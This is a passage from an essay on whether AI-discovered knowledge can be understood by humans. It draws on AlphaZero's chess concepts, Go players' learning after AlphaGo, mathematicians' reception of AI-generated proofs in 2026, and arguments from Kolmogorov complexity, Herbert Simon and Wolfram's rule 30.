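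They treated a concept as a list of weights, one for each internal number in a layer of the network. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. The researchers looked for weights that gave the preferred line a higher score than the rejected lines at every step, while keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible. This sets most of them to zero. Suppose a layer had just three numbers, which were 2, 7 and 1 in the preferred line and 5, 3 and 1 in a rejected one. A positive weight on the second number alone would be enough to separate the lines. One of the layers they used has 16,384 numbers. (Some concepts work the other way round, because the preferred line avoids something.)

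This produced far too many candidates, so the researchers filtered them in two ways.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. For each concept, the researchers looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. For the concepts they report in detail, students improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the concept itself seems to have helped. Choosing students in this way removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts. A concept could drop out because the earlier versions already knew it too well, so not all of those removed were necessarily unteachable.

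The second filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's internal numbers for positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the patterns in each set, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. The filter is a reasonable test of whether an idea is rare in human play, but a grandmaster might know an idea well and seldom get the chance to use it.

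Four grandmasters, all current or former world title holders, then took part. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh. Each worked on three or four concepts. For each concept, they first tried to solve four puzzles, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried four new puzzles. Nobody gave them names or verbal explanations for the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

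| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

(The published table gives the last score as 7 out of 15, but the gain printed beside it is consistent with 7 out of 16.) Together the players went from 13 correct solutions to 24. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

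One puzzle shows what they were learning. The grandmaster developed White's bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero instead moved it two squares further along the same diagonal to attack a knight, tempting Black to chase the bishop away with a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen, but the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible trade, and come out ahead. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose.

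A club player can follow this after seeing the moves, but saying what it has in common with the other puzzles for the same concept is much harder. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactical threats for long-term aims, but they admit that their descriptions may not capture it. The grandmasters seem to have gained some feel for an idea that nobody has managed to state, whereas physicists can state quantum mechanics but struggle to get a feel for it.

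The experiment's obvious weakness is that it had no human control group studying random positions from AlphaZero's games, although the student networks had such a comparison. The grandmasters might have improved simply because the first puzzles taught them to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for strange moves. Because the experiment had only four players and about a hundred puzzle attempts, I would treat the result as good evidence that some machine concepts are teachable, but as very weak evidence about how well people learn them.

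The AlphaZero study does not estimate how many concepts are unteachable. The researchers wanted concepts that would help people, so before showing any to grandmasters, they discarded those that a student network could not learn. It is also hard to tell why players failed to improve on some of the remaining concepts, because they had limited time and could not try out their own moves to see how AlphaZero would reply. The 2023 version of the paper describes one concept that a player did not learn, and suggests that some positions may be inherently hard for humans. A better study of what humans cannot learn would pick concepts at random, including ones the student network could not learn, and give the players months with each.

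### What Go players learned after 2016

Go players had less warning than chess players. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, by four games to one. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone further from the edge than professionals thought sensible at that stage. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play estimated the chance of a person choosing it at about 1 in 10,000. The move worked very well, and professionals can now explain how it supported stones elsewhere on the board.

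The change in ordinary play was perhaps more important. Teachers used to tell students not to invade a corner early in the game, because the opponent would get a strong wall of stones facing the centre in return. Programs repeatedly invaded early and won. Professionals concluded that they had overvalued the wall, and the early invasion became routine. Players had corrected a judgement they already knew how to make, without needing a new concept.

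In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues measured the effect by using a strong program to assess more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had improved little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo's victories. Players also tried new moves more often, and those moves became better. Some of the gain must come from memorising openings that programs recommend, but memory is less help with a move that nobody has played before. Free programs such as Leela Zero, which appeared in late 2017, probably helped too, because players could try any move they liked and see the reply.

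People have even learned from one machine how to beat another. Researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it found that KataGo often failed to respond when an opponent slowly encircled a large ring of its stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied this strategy and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based opponent without a computer's help. Pelrine could use the strategy because it was simple enough to describe in a sentence.

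### How far chess resembles technology

Go and chess have exact rules and small boards, and a legal move never fails. Engineers have to deal with worn parts, impure materials and careless users, so a design that works only when everything goes exactly right is seldom useful. A process with 549 steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of ruining the result, would succeed about once in 250 attempts. Thompson's evolved circuit made mistakes when someone opened the laboratory windows. The need for robustness may therefore favour designs that rest on a few general principles, which people tend to find easier to learn.

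This bears on the researcher David Manheim's question of whether practical domains resemble endgames, but it is only a weak reason for optimism. Factories can already make computer chips in roughly a thousand steps because they measure the results and correct errors along the way. A tablebase can adjust in a similar way, since it contains an answer to every reply. Robust things are also not always simple. Living cells survive heat, injury and infection, but biologists are still far from understanding them completely.

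The argument also hardly applies to algorithms, because a computer carries out each step almost perfectly. A superintelligence could write a program as obscure as the 549-move win, and it would run as reliably as one that people understood.

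## What human readers have made of AI's mathematical proofs

A mathematical proof gives a reason for every step, whereas a chess tablebase lists winning moves without explaining them. A proof is therefore closer to the explanation that a superintelligence might offer us. In 2026 AI systems settled hundreds of open mathematical questions, and experts had to try to understand the results. They understood some within weeks but have barely started on others.

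### Results that people absorbed quickly

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten grid with neighbours one unit apart has 180 such pairs. If you shrink the grid so that neighbours are a fifth of a unit apart, it has 268. Two points are now one unit apart if they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps one way and four the other (since 3² + 4² = 5²). Larger grids with well-chosen spacings give slightly more pairs per point, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

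An internal OpenAI model disproved a mathematical conjecture in May 2026. The Decoder reported that month, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof, so experts could follow it almost from the start.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a few numbers into new ones by adding and multiplying. One such map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). You can undo it by subtracting the square of the second number from the first. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches small regions near each point, is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever a map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another map of the same kind undoes it.

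By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. Anyone can check it by computing one determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it was extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Mathematicians therefore knew at once that it was right, and Tao wrote his post to try to understand it as well.

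A result from August gives better evidence of understanding, because a mathematician found his own proof of it. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann Hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter lie on a single vertical line. Anthropic reports that Claude failed to prove the hypothesis when asked, but produced as a by-product the weaker result that more than 67.25 per cent of these zeros lie on the line and are simple, meaning that no two coincide. Brian Conrey proved in 1989 that more than two fifths lie on the line, and improvements between then and August had been small.

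Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, mathematicians at Anthropic, studied Claude's argument. Three weeks after the announcement, Youness Lamzouri of the Université de Lorraine lectured on it in Bonn to a general mathematical audience. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites both a new proof that Lamzouri posted in September and another author's October preprint, which raises the figure to 67.35 per cent. Lamzouri had an advantage, however, because Claude had built on mathematicians' existing ideas, so experts needed to learn only what was new.

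### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results together. The journalist Konstantin Kakaes reported that most of them came from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) complains that the company spread the results over 719 files and did not credit ideas properly. She thinks anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and which are well known.

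About 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena, and a sign error has already invalidated three of the others. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far.

One of the results was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns problems like one in which each person in a large group must choose a colour. Each rule links two people, and either person's colour determines the other's. If some set of choices satisfies every rule, it is easy to find. You give one person a colour, follow the rules to everyone linked to them, and start again with another colour if you reach a contradiction.

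But suppose the best choice satisfies only 99 per cent of the rules. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, even finding a choice that satisfies 1 per cent is NP-hard. This means that a fast general method for finding such a choice would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

The theorem has consequences for more practical problems. Suppose you want to divide guests between two rooms so as to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. A known algorithm always separates at least 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best division would. The theorem implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

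Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. He quotes her first reaction, that the paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It relied on earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and many of the citations were irrelevant. She had to use Astra, an OpenAI model, to find out how well the central construction worked, an answer it assembled from claims scattered through the paper.

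Moshkovitz also found the main idea strange. Proofs in this area usually encode each possible choice as a long string, designed so that a checker who reads only a few symbols will probably notice a false encoding. Complexity theorists already had several such codes, including the "long code" and the "short code". OpenAI's proof uses a new code with a complicated recursive construction, which Moshkovitz called "some alien craziness". She thought people had a lot to learn "from the aliens", but that there might also be a proof using a more natural code.

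The writing of the Unique Games proof was easy to improve. By 18 October someone had asked Claude for a better version and got one, according to a commentator quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon. The commentator asked why OpenAI hadn't done the same. Better writing removes one obstacle to understanding the proof, though it doesn't show that anyone has understood it.

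Number theorists made visible progress on another result of that autumn, which rules out hypothetical zeros called Siegel zeros. Tao posted a sketch of the proof on 19 October. The next day, in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited readers to apply such arguments to the "tenth discriminant" problem, an older question with a well-known connection to Siegel zeros. Mathematicians often try a new method on a familiar problem to find out what makes the method work. Tao wanted people to use AI to improve their understanding instead of replacing it.

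Quanta Magazine published *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* in December 2026. The conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, the determinant takes a few thousand multiplications, while a standard method for the permanent takes about 20 million. Roughly, the conjecture is that no method can avoid a gap in the work required that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Having two proofs should help readers, who can start with the clearer one, but both are too recent for anyone to know how well people will understand them.

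### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis in terms of chance. If each whole number x had a 1/ln x chance of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498. The Riemann Hypothesis says that the error in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to. For a million, the square root is 1,000 and the error is 129.

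On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. It also covers the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for a family of related functions. He published about 17.5 million lines of Lean code but no paper.

Volunteers certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), endorsed by the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, declares "full confidence" in it. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves that exact statement, and several independently written checkers accepted every step. The theorem is almost certainly true, but Kevin Buzzard, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

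In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted proofs by how well people had digested them. All three came with Lean versions. The most digested proof shows that a smooth flow of a frictionless fluid can break down after a finite time, and it has a human-readable paper. The second, which is not the OpenAI proof that Bastounis and colleagues criticised, shows the same for a fluid with friction. Its paper needs work, but the strategy is clear and follows a route that experts expected. The proof uses a computer to build an approximate solution that breaks down, then shows that an exact one lies close to it. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last, though Tao noted that people could ask its human author for help.

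Alpöge may be less help than that suggests. He wrote in his announcement that he had little mastery of one of the main subjects involved and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge also said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take about 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this figure was a joke and that he had deliberately made the document long. It was actually 60,000 pages, which would still take about eight years to read. He added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

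He soon turned out to be right about much of the Lean code. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a new version that proves the same theorems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its length as about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one. A person reading one line a minute for eight hours a day would need a hundred years to read the original and a little over five months to read the compact edition. The readable edition is the longer of the two, so the shortest version of a proof is not always the easiest to follow.

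### How the proof works, and what the guides leave out

Within a day of the release, mathematicians had mapped the argument. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the error in the count of primes. A zero on the line adds a wave that grows about as fast as the square root of x, while a zero to the right of it would add one that grows faster. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into three stages:

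1. Arithmetic shows that certain weighted counts of primes stay below a limit only slightly larger than √x. This holds throughout a series of long stretches, each running from some number Y to Y^(3/2), such as from a million to a billion.
2. Analysis shows that a zero to the right of the line would push the counts above this limit somewhere in those stretches. So there is no such zero.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left of it either.

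The first stage is the hard one. Alpöge traces it to an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler analogue of the Riemann Hypothesis. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repeats. So a polynomial of degree 100 can have a root that repeats ten times at no more than ten points. The more times each root repeats, the fewer points there can be.

Whole numbers have nothing that obviously corresponds to a repeated root. Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts as a substitute, a known way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Each extra lift in a chain acts like one more repetition. To count primes up to x, Claude suggested a chain of about √x lifts, or about a thousand when x is a million. Alpöge expected the number of lifts to astonish other mathematicians.

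People can therefore already describe the strategy, but most written accounts do not prove the hard part. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and extended it to 265 pages the next day, with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to 13 hypotheses that it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but also leaves the crucial arithmetic bound unproved.

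*On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared at the end of November and has a more ambitious title. If other mathematicians find that the proof in it is complete, a complete written proof will have followed the Lean version within about ten days.

Many mathematicians want such explanations. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

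The main cases compare as follows:

| Result, 2026 | What people were given | How people checked it | Human explanation by 5 December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit distance (May) | A written disproof | Nine outside mathematicians | Experts followed it the same month |
| Jacobian conjecture (by July) | One counterexample | Direct calculation | Tao's account in July |
| Two thirds of zeta zeros (August) | A paper | Two mathematicians, and Lean | A lecture after three weeks, then a new proof |
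| Unique Games (October) | A badly written paper and a Lean proof | Lean | A clearer version by Claude within 12 days |
| Frictionless fluids (November) | A readable paper and a Lean proof | Lean | Available on release |
| Fluids with friction (November) | A rough paper and a Lean proof | Lean | Strategy clear on release |
| Riemann Hypothesis (November) | 17.5 million lines of Lean | Lean and several independent checkers | Strategy within a day, and most guides omit the hardest stage |

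### Bad writing, length and strange ideas

A proof may be unreadable because its author explains it badly, because it is too long, or because it contains ideas unlike any that people have had. If a clearer explanation of the same argument makes it readable, the problem was the writing, and if it takes a shorter argument, the problem was length. If experts had a short, well-written proof and still could not see why its central ideas worked, the obstacle would be the ideas themselves.

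Bad writing explains a lot of the difficulty readers have had so far with AI's proofs. In August Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", which roughly means that one can describe it consistently using complex numbers. The accompanying paper, which he wrote using Claude, was nearly 100 pages long, an ordinary length for a difficult result. Quanta Magazine quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid as calling the paper "so poorly written". Most of Moshkovitz's complaints about the Unique Games paper were also about the writing. Journals send back papers by humans who make the same mistakes.

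Length is clearly a large part of the problem with the Riemann proof, but Alpöge's remark and the shorter Lean version make 60,000 pages a poor estimate of how long the proof has to be. Nobody knows how far it can shrink. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) puts the readable edition at about 478,000 lines and reports that progress then slowed. More than 2,000 further changes, merged over the next two days, cut the number of definitions and intermediate results behind the final theorem by only 1.5 per cent. Dehaye thinks that going further will take a bigger idea. Two days is too short a time to tell, but if he is right, shortening the proof further is a matter of concepts as well as editing, as it was with Boolos's curious inference.

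The evidence for ideas with no human counterpart is much weaker. The best candidate is the new code in the Unique Games proof. Moshkovitz called it alien, but that was on the evening the paper came out, when its bad writing would have made any idea look stranger. Specialists already know most of the ingredients of the Riemann proof. Even its chain of theta lifts repeats a known operation, though a surprising number of times. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio described the proof as drawing on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Few people know all of that, so the proof may be much easier for a group to understand than for any one reader.

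Every concept in a Lean proof must also be definable in human terms, because Lean requires each new object to be defined using older ones, back to definitions that people wrote. A reader can look up what any object is and check any step that uses it. They may still not see why anybody would want such an object, and the chain of definitions may be too long to hold in mind. People can therefore use the correct argument but may not grasp it intuitively.

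### Why a few months cannot show closure

By 5 December mathematicians had had the Unique Games proof for 60 days and the Riemann proof for 15. Human proofs often take longer than that to check. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, in three papers totalling 68 pages. Other mathematicians took about three years to satisfy themselves that it was complete, and one book explaining it runs to about 500 pages. In a more extreme case described by Quanta Magazine, Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages, and a computer check of it was completed in November 2026.

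Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to reconstruct the ideas in the Riemann proof for themselves. If he is right, we should expect their failure to do so by Christmas whether or not humans can understand the proof. Failure would suggest that humans cannot understand it even in principle only if it continued despite plenty of time and help. So far mathematicians have had very little of either, and no group of able number theorists has spent a year studying the proof with a patient, expert teacher.

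AI may also help people read proofs faster. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that an expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in it. Such models can help people find their way around a long argument, although someone who only asks a model whether it is correct will not learn much from the answer.

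Understanding these proofs would not rule out closure either. Current AI systems learned mathematics from human papers, and in 2026 they mostly answered questions that humans had asked, so their ideas start close to ours. A superintelligence that had developed its own mathematics for a long time might be much harder to follow.

People may also fail to understand a proof because they have little reason to try. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, argues that mathematicians should get the same kind of academic credit for a "motivated explanation" as they traditionally have for proving something new. This seems sensible now that machines can supply the proofs. McBurnett quotes a lecture in which Tao similarly says that a result should eventually be "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

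### What a theorem is good for

Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, goes further and treats understanding, rather than theorems by themselves, as the real product of mathematics, a view he takes from the mathematician Bill Thurston. His example is a theorem from one of his own papers, which he found shockingly easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding concepts that made it easy to express. Other mathematicians took up those concepts, which appeared in a 700-page book, and Bessis used one of his definitions to solve a classical problem.

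On this view, we have gained very little so far from a Lean proof that nobody has read, although it may contain concepts as useful as his. An engineer might disagree, because sometimes it is enough to know that a theorem is true. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to be right only if the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis held. With a later improvement by Eric Bach, a 300-digit number is definitely prime if it passes the test for every base up to about 950,000. Programmers can now rely on this without understanding Alpöge's proof, but they gain little, since they already had faster tests with a negligible chance of error and a slower one that needed no unproved hypothesis.

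Most of the other theorems are even further from being technologies. OpenAI's release included a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, which engineers use to split a signal into frequencies. The standard method takes about n log n steps for n measurements. The new one reduces the power of the logarithm from 1 to about 0.9999999999999. For a billion measurements this would save roughly one step in a trillion, even if each step took no longer than before. Another result shows that a device called an oracle exists that would let quantum computers carry out any given operation efficiently, but it gives no efficient way to build the oracle.

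Aaronson said in October that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results. He had no doubt that if the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372, they would find new uses for them, some of them practical. He also mentioned that people could instead leave AI models to understand and apply the ideas. If they do, the first technology based on one of these proofs may arrive before any human understands the idea behind it, even if someone could have understood it after a few years of study.

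## How common such technologies could be, and whether a superintelligence could find them

A few unexplained chips and unread proofs are little evidence of how many technologies are beyond human understanding. Any such technology that a superintelligence could give us must be too hard for humans to understand but easy enough for some physically possible mind to discover.

A bicycle fails the first condition. To see how something could fail the second, suppose a box has 1,000 switches. One setting cures a disease, and every other setting does nothing. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings, or about 10³⁰¹, and trying a wrong one doesn't show how close it is to the right one. Unless some theory pointed to the answer, even a superintelligence with a computer the size of a galaxy would have no realistic chance of finding the cure.

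How many incomprehensible technologies people might actually meet depends on how much lies between these two bounds. (A superintelligence might also find a device without understanding it, as Thompson's computer found its circuit. Such a device would count here, although nobody could explain it to anyone.)

### Most designs have no short description

The mathematics of descriptions gives one reason to expect a lot between the bounds. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has a very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than one that lists every toss.

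Engineers can write any design as a string, such as the 1,800 bits that set up Thompson's chip. Yampolskiy's argument about explanations relied on how few strings anyone can shorten by ten bits or more, which we can work out by counting programs. To shorten one of the chip's strings by that much, we would need a program of at most 1,790 bits. The number of such programs is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁷⁹⁰ = 2¹⁷⁹¹ − 1

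and each prints at most one string. There are 2¹⁸⁰⁰ strings, so these programs can print fewer than 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512, of them. Fewer than 1 in 500,000 can lose 20 bits. The same count works for strings of any length, so most possible designs have no short description.

But most possible designs also do nothing useful, like Thompson's first random circuits. The useful ones are a tiny and far from random sample, and the counting argument gives no information about whether they tend to have shorter descriptions than the rest.

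A short description is also different from an explanation. Suppose someone chooses an encryption key by tossing a coin 128 times. The chance that some program more than 20 bits shorter than the key can produce it is less than one in a million. Engineers still understand exactly how the encryption works, because almost any other key would have worked just as well. Conversely, a short program can produce a complete endgame tablebase, including wins that nobody can follow. Kolmogorov complexity does not count how long the program takes to run.

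No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, either. If one could, we could use it in a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first with a complexity of more than a million bits. That second program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string it printed would have a complexity of less than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Neither we nor a superintelligence can therefore have a general method for finding out whether a design has a shorter description that everyone has missed.

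### Machinery that nobody designed to be understood

Living cells are better evidence than random strings because they work. Natural selection kept whatever helped cells reproduce, however hard it was to explain. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute reported stripping a bacterium down to 473 genes, fewer than any other known cell that could grow on its own in the laboratory. The cell needed nearly all of these genes to live or to grow well, but nobody knew what 149 of them did. Biologists have since learned what many of the 149 do.

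In 1958 the physicist Walter Elsasser argued that the fine structure of a cell's molecules would affect its behaviour at every level, so biologists could not average the details away. If he was right, people might never be able to explain how organisms work. Herbert Simon (1962) replied in *The Architecture of Complexity* that Elsasser had overlooked how cells are organised. Cells contain parts such as the nucleus, which contain smaller parts. Simon argued that the details that drive a cell's fast chemistry can be separated from those that control its slow development, and he saw no reason to despair of untangling the causes.

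Biologists have since worked out the genetic code and how cells build proteins, so Simon seems to have been right about much of it. Cells are good evidence that useful machinery can take people a very long time to understand, but much weaker evidence that some machinery is impossible for people to understand, because biologists keep making progress.

### Two watchmakers

Simon also gave a reason to expect complicated things to be fairly easy to understand. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever a watchmaker puts down an unfinished assembly, it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so when he is interrupted he loses all his work on it. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. Each watch takes him 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 small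 assemblies, and when he is interrupted he loses only the one he is working on.

Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. To complete an assembly of n parts he has to add n in a row without interruption, which on average takes

(1/0.99ⁿ − 1)/0.01

attempts at adding a part. For ten parts this is about 10.6, so Hora needs about 1,170 attempts for all 111 assemblies. For 1,000 parts it is about 2.3 million. At one attempt a second, Hora would finish a watch in about 20 minutes, and Tempus would need 27 days of non-stop work. Tempus is therefore about 2,000 times slower. (Simon's own rough estimate was 4,000.)

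Simon thought evolution works in a similar way, because complicated things appear much sooner if they can form from smaller stable parts. We should therefore expect most complicated things in nature to be made of parts that are themselves made of parts.

Such systems are also easier to understand. Simon describes a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room settles to a single temperature within hours, while the differences between rooms last for days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe what happens next. Simon calls a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those within each part. He says that vanishingly few conceivable systems have this property, but that many systems in nature do.

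Separate parts also help inventors. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. There are 100¹⁰ combinations, so a thief trying them blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can solve one dial at a time and needs only about 500 attempts. A superintelligence would need the clicks too. Without them, opening the safe would take it about 1,600 years on average at a billion attempts a second, and a safe with 20 dials would take far longer than the age of the universe.

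However, an inventor can get clues from a design that has no separate parts, as Thompson's program did by scoring each circuit as a whole. A superintelligence that designed devices in simulation could also build them without separate parts, as Tempus did, because interruptions would not destroy its unfinished work.

Separate parts also make machines easier to repair and improve. A mechanic can replace a car's water pump because the pump's job depends very little on the rest of the car. If every part depended strongly on every other part, any improvement might mean redesigning the whole machine. This seems a better reason than the watchmakers to expect a superintelligence's designs to have separate parts, since it would presumably want to keep improving them. This reason applies less to things that people replace instead of repairing, such as computer chips. Even a machine with separate parts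 could take longer than a lifetime to learn if the parts were nested 40 levels deep, with new concepts at every level.

### Running a rule to see what happens

Even a design with simple parts may behave in a way that nobody can predict. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram has spent more than forty years studying this in cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule determines each new row from the one above. In rule 30, a new cell is black if exactly one of these statements is true:

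- The cell above and to the left is black.
- At least one of the other two nearest cells above (directly above, and above to the right) is black.

When Rule 30 starts from a single black cell, its first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111, with 1 for black and 0 for white. The centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1. Wolfram (2019) reports in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that 500,025,038 of the first billion cells in this column are black, and that he has never found a significant departure from randomness.

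To find the thousandth cell in the column, we can run the rule for a thousand rows, which takes up to about a million cell updates. Nobody knows a quick formula. There is one for a column of rule 150, in which a new cell is black if an odd number of the three cells above it are black. If we count the single black cell as row 1, the cell just beside the centre in row n is black when 2 divides n an odd number of times. Since 1,000,000 = 2⁶ × 15,625, 2 divides it six times, so the cell in the millionth row is white.

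The two rules differ very little. If p, q and r are the three cells above, from left to right, rule 150 adds p + q + r and makes the new cell black if the total is odd. Rule 30 does the same with p + q + r + qr.

Wolfram suspects, but has not proved, that rule 30 is computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what it does is to run it step by step. In 2019 he offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column, including whether there is a shortcut for computing it. All three remained open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30*, a page on the website of the hobby project Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) settles a small part of one question by proving that the column never becomes permanently black or permanently white.

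If rule 30 is irreducible, a superintelligence could run it faster than we can but could not skip the steps. This would limit prediction, but people would still understand the rule, which is simple enough for a child to learn. For many years Wolfram's company used rule 30 to produce random numbers in its software, where it was useful because its output was so hard to predict.

### Pockets of reducibility

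Some features of rule 30 do have shortcuts. Along the right-hand edge of the pattern, a white triangle begins at every second row, and its size depends only on how many times 2 divides the row number. Rows 2, 6 and 10 have the smallest triangles, and rows 4, 12 and 20 have the next size up. So we can work out the size of the triangle at row one billion without running the rule, but this doesn't help us predict the centre column.

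Wolfram calls such features "pockets of reducibility" and thinks that every irreducible system contains infinitely many. Israeli and Goldenfeld independently support part of this in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They replaced cellular automata with coarser ones that reproduce the large-scale behaviour and ignore the small details. Some automata that seemed irreducible became predictable. According to *Prediction* (2010), these included rule 110, which is a universal computer. The same source notes that each of the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office follows a path that is unpredictable after a few collisions, but an engineer designing a heater needs only the temperature.

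In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram asks what minds larger than ours could do. He thinks brains cope with the world by finding pockets of reducibility, which are parts of it that can be predicted without working through every step, and that our concepts correspond to these pockets. Human languages each have about 30,000 common words. A bigger brain might have millions, and more working memory, so it could hold more pockets in mind at once and build on them. It might also notice that an idea from one science solves a problem in another, when no human could know enough about both. But Wolfram thinks irreducible processes would "ultimately overpower" any brain, however large.

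This gives a rough picture of the region between the two bounds, which contains the pockets that a bigger brain could use and ours could not. Wolfram expects that such a brain could give us simplified explanations, but that we would miss many of its abstractions, like a dog that hears a philosophy discussion and catches only an occasional "sit" or "fetch".

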